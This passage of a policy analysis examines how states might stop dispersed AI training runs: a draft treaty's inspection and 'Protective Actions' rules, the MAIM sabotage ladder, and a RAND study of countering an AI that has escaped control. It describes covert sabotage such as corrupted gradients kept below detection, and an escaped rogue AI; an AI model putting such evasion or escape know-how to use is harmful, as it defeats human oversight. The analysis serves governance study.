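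Taiwan makes most of the chips but has no seat at the United Nations, and China claims it as its own territory. The draft's commentary suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear safeguards, under which international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear plants even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A member could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, or destroy them under supervision. This rule is a response to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. The rule would work only if the departing state obeyed it. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China each install switches that can permanently disable the other's chips. The switches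 would have to be installed before any dispute began.

### Suspected violations by a member

When one member suspects another, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The matter can then go to the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must give inspectors access within 24 hours. During the wait, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.

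These rules suit a large data centre better than a small node. A day is long enough to upload a 320-gigabyte model three times over a 100-megabit line, and the draft does not let inspectors cut the connection. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. At that rate, visiting all 34 nodes of Rahman's network for 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than a year and a half. The first visit might reveal the addresses of the rest, however, and a cooperative host could send its own police to them at once. For distributed training, the coalition should count all the sites of one suspected network as a single inspection and let inspectors disconnect the machines from the internet immediately.

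A bigger weakness is that the Council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both powers run independent intelligence efforts. It also requires members to offer asylum to people who report violations and to their families, which would give a scientist on a secret government project somewhere to go. The draft encourages members to spy on non-members but does not oblige them to.

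If the evidence is credible, any member may take what the draft calls Protective Actions against another member or a non-member. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, the acting state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

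Scher and colleagues want this in writing because they believe an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. They base the threat on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and cite the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedent. Those attacks prove that states are willing to act this way, but not that it is lawful. A treaty cannot bind countries that never joined it, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The members could therefore promise not to punish one another for bombing an outsider, but they could not make the bombing legal. The argument is stronger against a member, since that state accepted the rule in advance, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent to future force in such general terms.

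Much depends on how "credible" is interpreted, because a state that loses patience with the Council can judge the evidence for itself, act, and face review only later. Mistakes are more likely with small nodes because unlawful ones are so hard to tell from lawful ones.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for stopping foreign AI projects relies on deterrence and does not need a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it or escape control. Each would disable the other's project first, and because each knows this, neither dares to try. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists by default.

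"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of escalation that starts with spying. The second step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the weights, data or chips so that the model turns out badly. Training often goes wrong by itself, which helps hide the sabotage. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper recommends that governments agree on what each step means, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war, and that they build large data centres far from cities.

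The proposal depends on targets that everyone can see. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, and that burying one to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hiding the hardware by dispersing it would be cheaper. Rahman's network for 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $3.8 billion, although that is much less computation than the projects Hendrycks's group has in mind would use.

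*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, accepts that such a standoff may come about by default, but adds that it is stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is doing. Both are harder when a training run is dispersed. Suppose an intelligence agency has identified what it believes are all 34 sites of a network and is 95% sure of each. If its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about every site is 0.95³⁴, or about 17%. A strike on all of them would probably hit at least one building that isn't part of the network. Many of the sites would be in towns, so the advice to build far from cities would offer no protection. A strike on only some of the sites would slow the run without stopping it.

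*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that better security and surveillance may make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then rest on missiles alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Covert sabotage is most likely to become impossible at a government's best-guarded data centre. Small rented rooms are easier to break into, so dispersing the training could shift sabotage back towards covert methods.

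One quiet method would be to send the false updates that Long discusses, and Hendrycks and colleagues also list corrupted gradients as an option. To get past a careful coordinator's checks, the saboteur would need to make changes too small to notice and keep making them for months. That might delay a run or spoil its result, but it is a poor basis for deterrence because neither side could be sure it had worked.

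Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate a time when AI development "requires less centralization". They propose that AI programs would then inspect a site's code and report only whether it broke the rules. This would work only for known sites. For hidden ones, the strongest part of their strategy is the second, which treats AI chips like enriched uranium and tracks each one from the factory.

### Shutting down the internet

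If a system were spread across too many sites to attack one by one, a government might consider attacking them all at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three ways to do so: a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI programs sent to fight the rogue AI. The study concerns an AI that has already escaped and threatens catastrophe, a far more extreme case than an illegal training run.

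According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a press summary of the study, none of the three would be reliable. The internet has no central switch, so shutting it down completely would be nearly impossible, and trying would devastate the economy. A high-altitude explosion could provoke nuclear retaliation, and its effects are hard to confine. When the United States tested a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, streetlights failed in Hawaii, more than 1,400 kilometres away.

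One country can cut itself off much more easily. In 2011 Egypt's government stopped almost all internet traffic for five days, at a direct cost that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated at $90 million or more. A similar shutdown would delay a training run by only about five days. Nodes would finish their current round, wait, and synchronise when the connection returned, and any with a satellite link might not stop at all. A worldwide shutdown would also only delay training, since the chips and checkpoints would survive it. Both options would therefore do harm far out of proportion to their effect on a training network.

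### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty limits the size of training runs, so almost every foreign network is lawful where it runs, which puts it in the first row of the table. The United States and China, the two governments that Scher and colleagues need most, have only begun to talk. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. The announcement included no limit on training, and the next exchange was due by November.

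The Associated Press reported on 29 September that President Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A US government with that policy will not ask other countries to ban large training runs, and it could hardly accuse them of breaking a duty that it rejects for itself.

Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025, has 24 signatories, including Britain, Japan and Australia. According to Kurosaki, they have promised to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The group could coordinate chip controls quickly if its members wanted a halt, but its present aim is to secure their own AI industries. A permanent United Nations forum on cyber security began work in 2026, but the United States opposed giving it a separate group on international law. States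 are therefore unlikely to agree soon on when one may legally enter another's computers.

The incident channel could be useful even before any agreement on limits. If American or Chinese investigators found hijacked servers training a model in the other country, both governments would already regard the break-in as a crime. They could use the channel to arrange to isolate the machines on the same day, and learn from a case in which neither had to give up anything.
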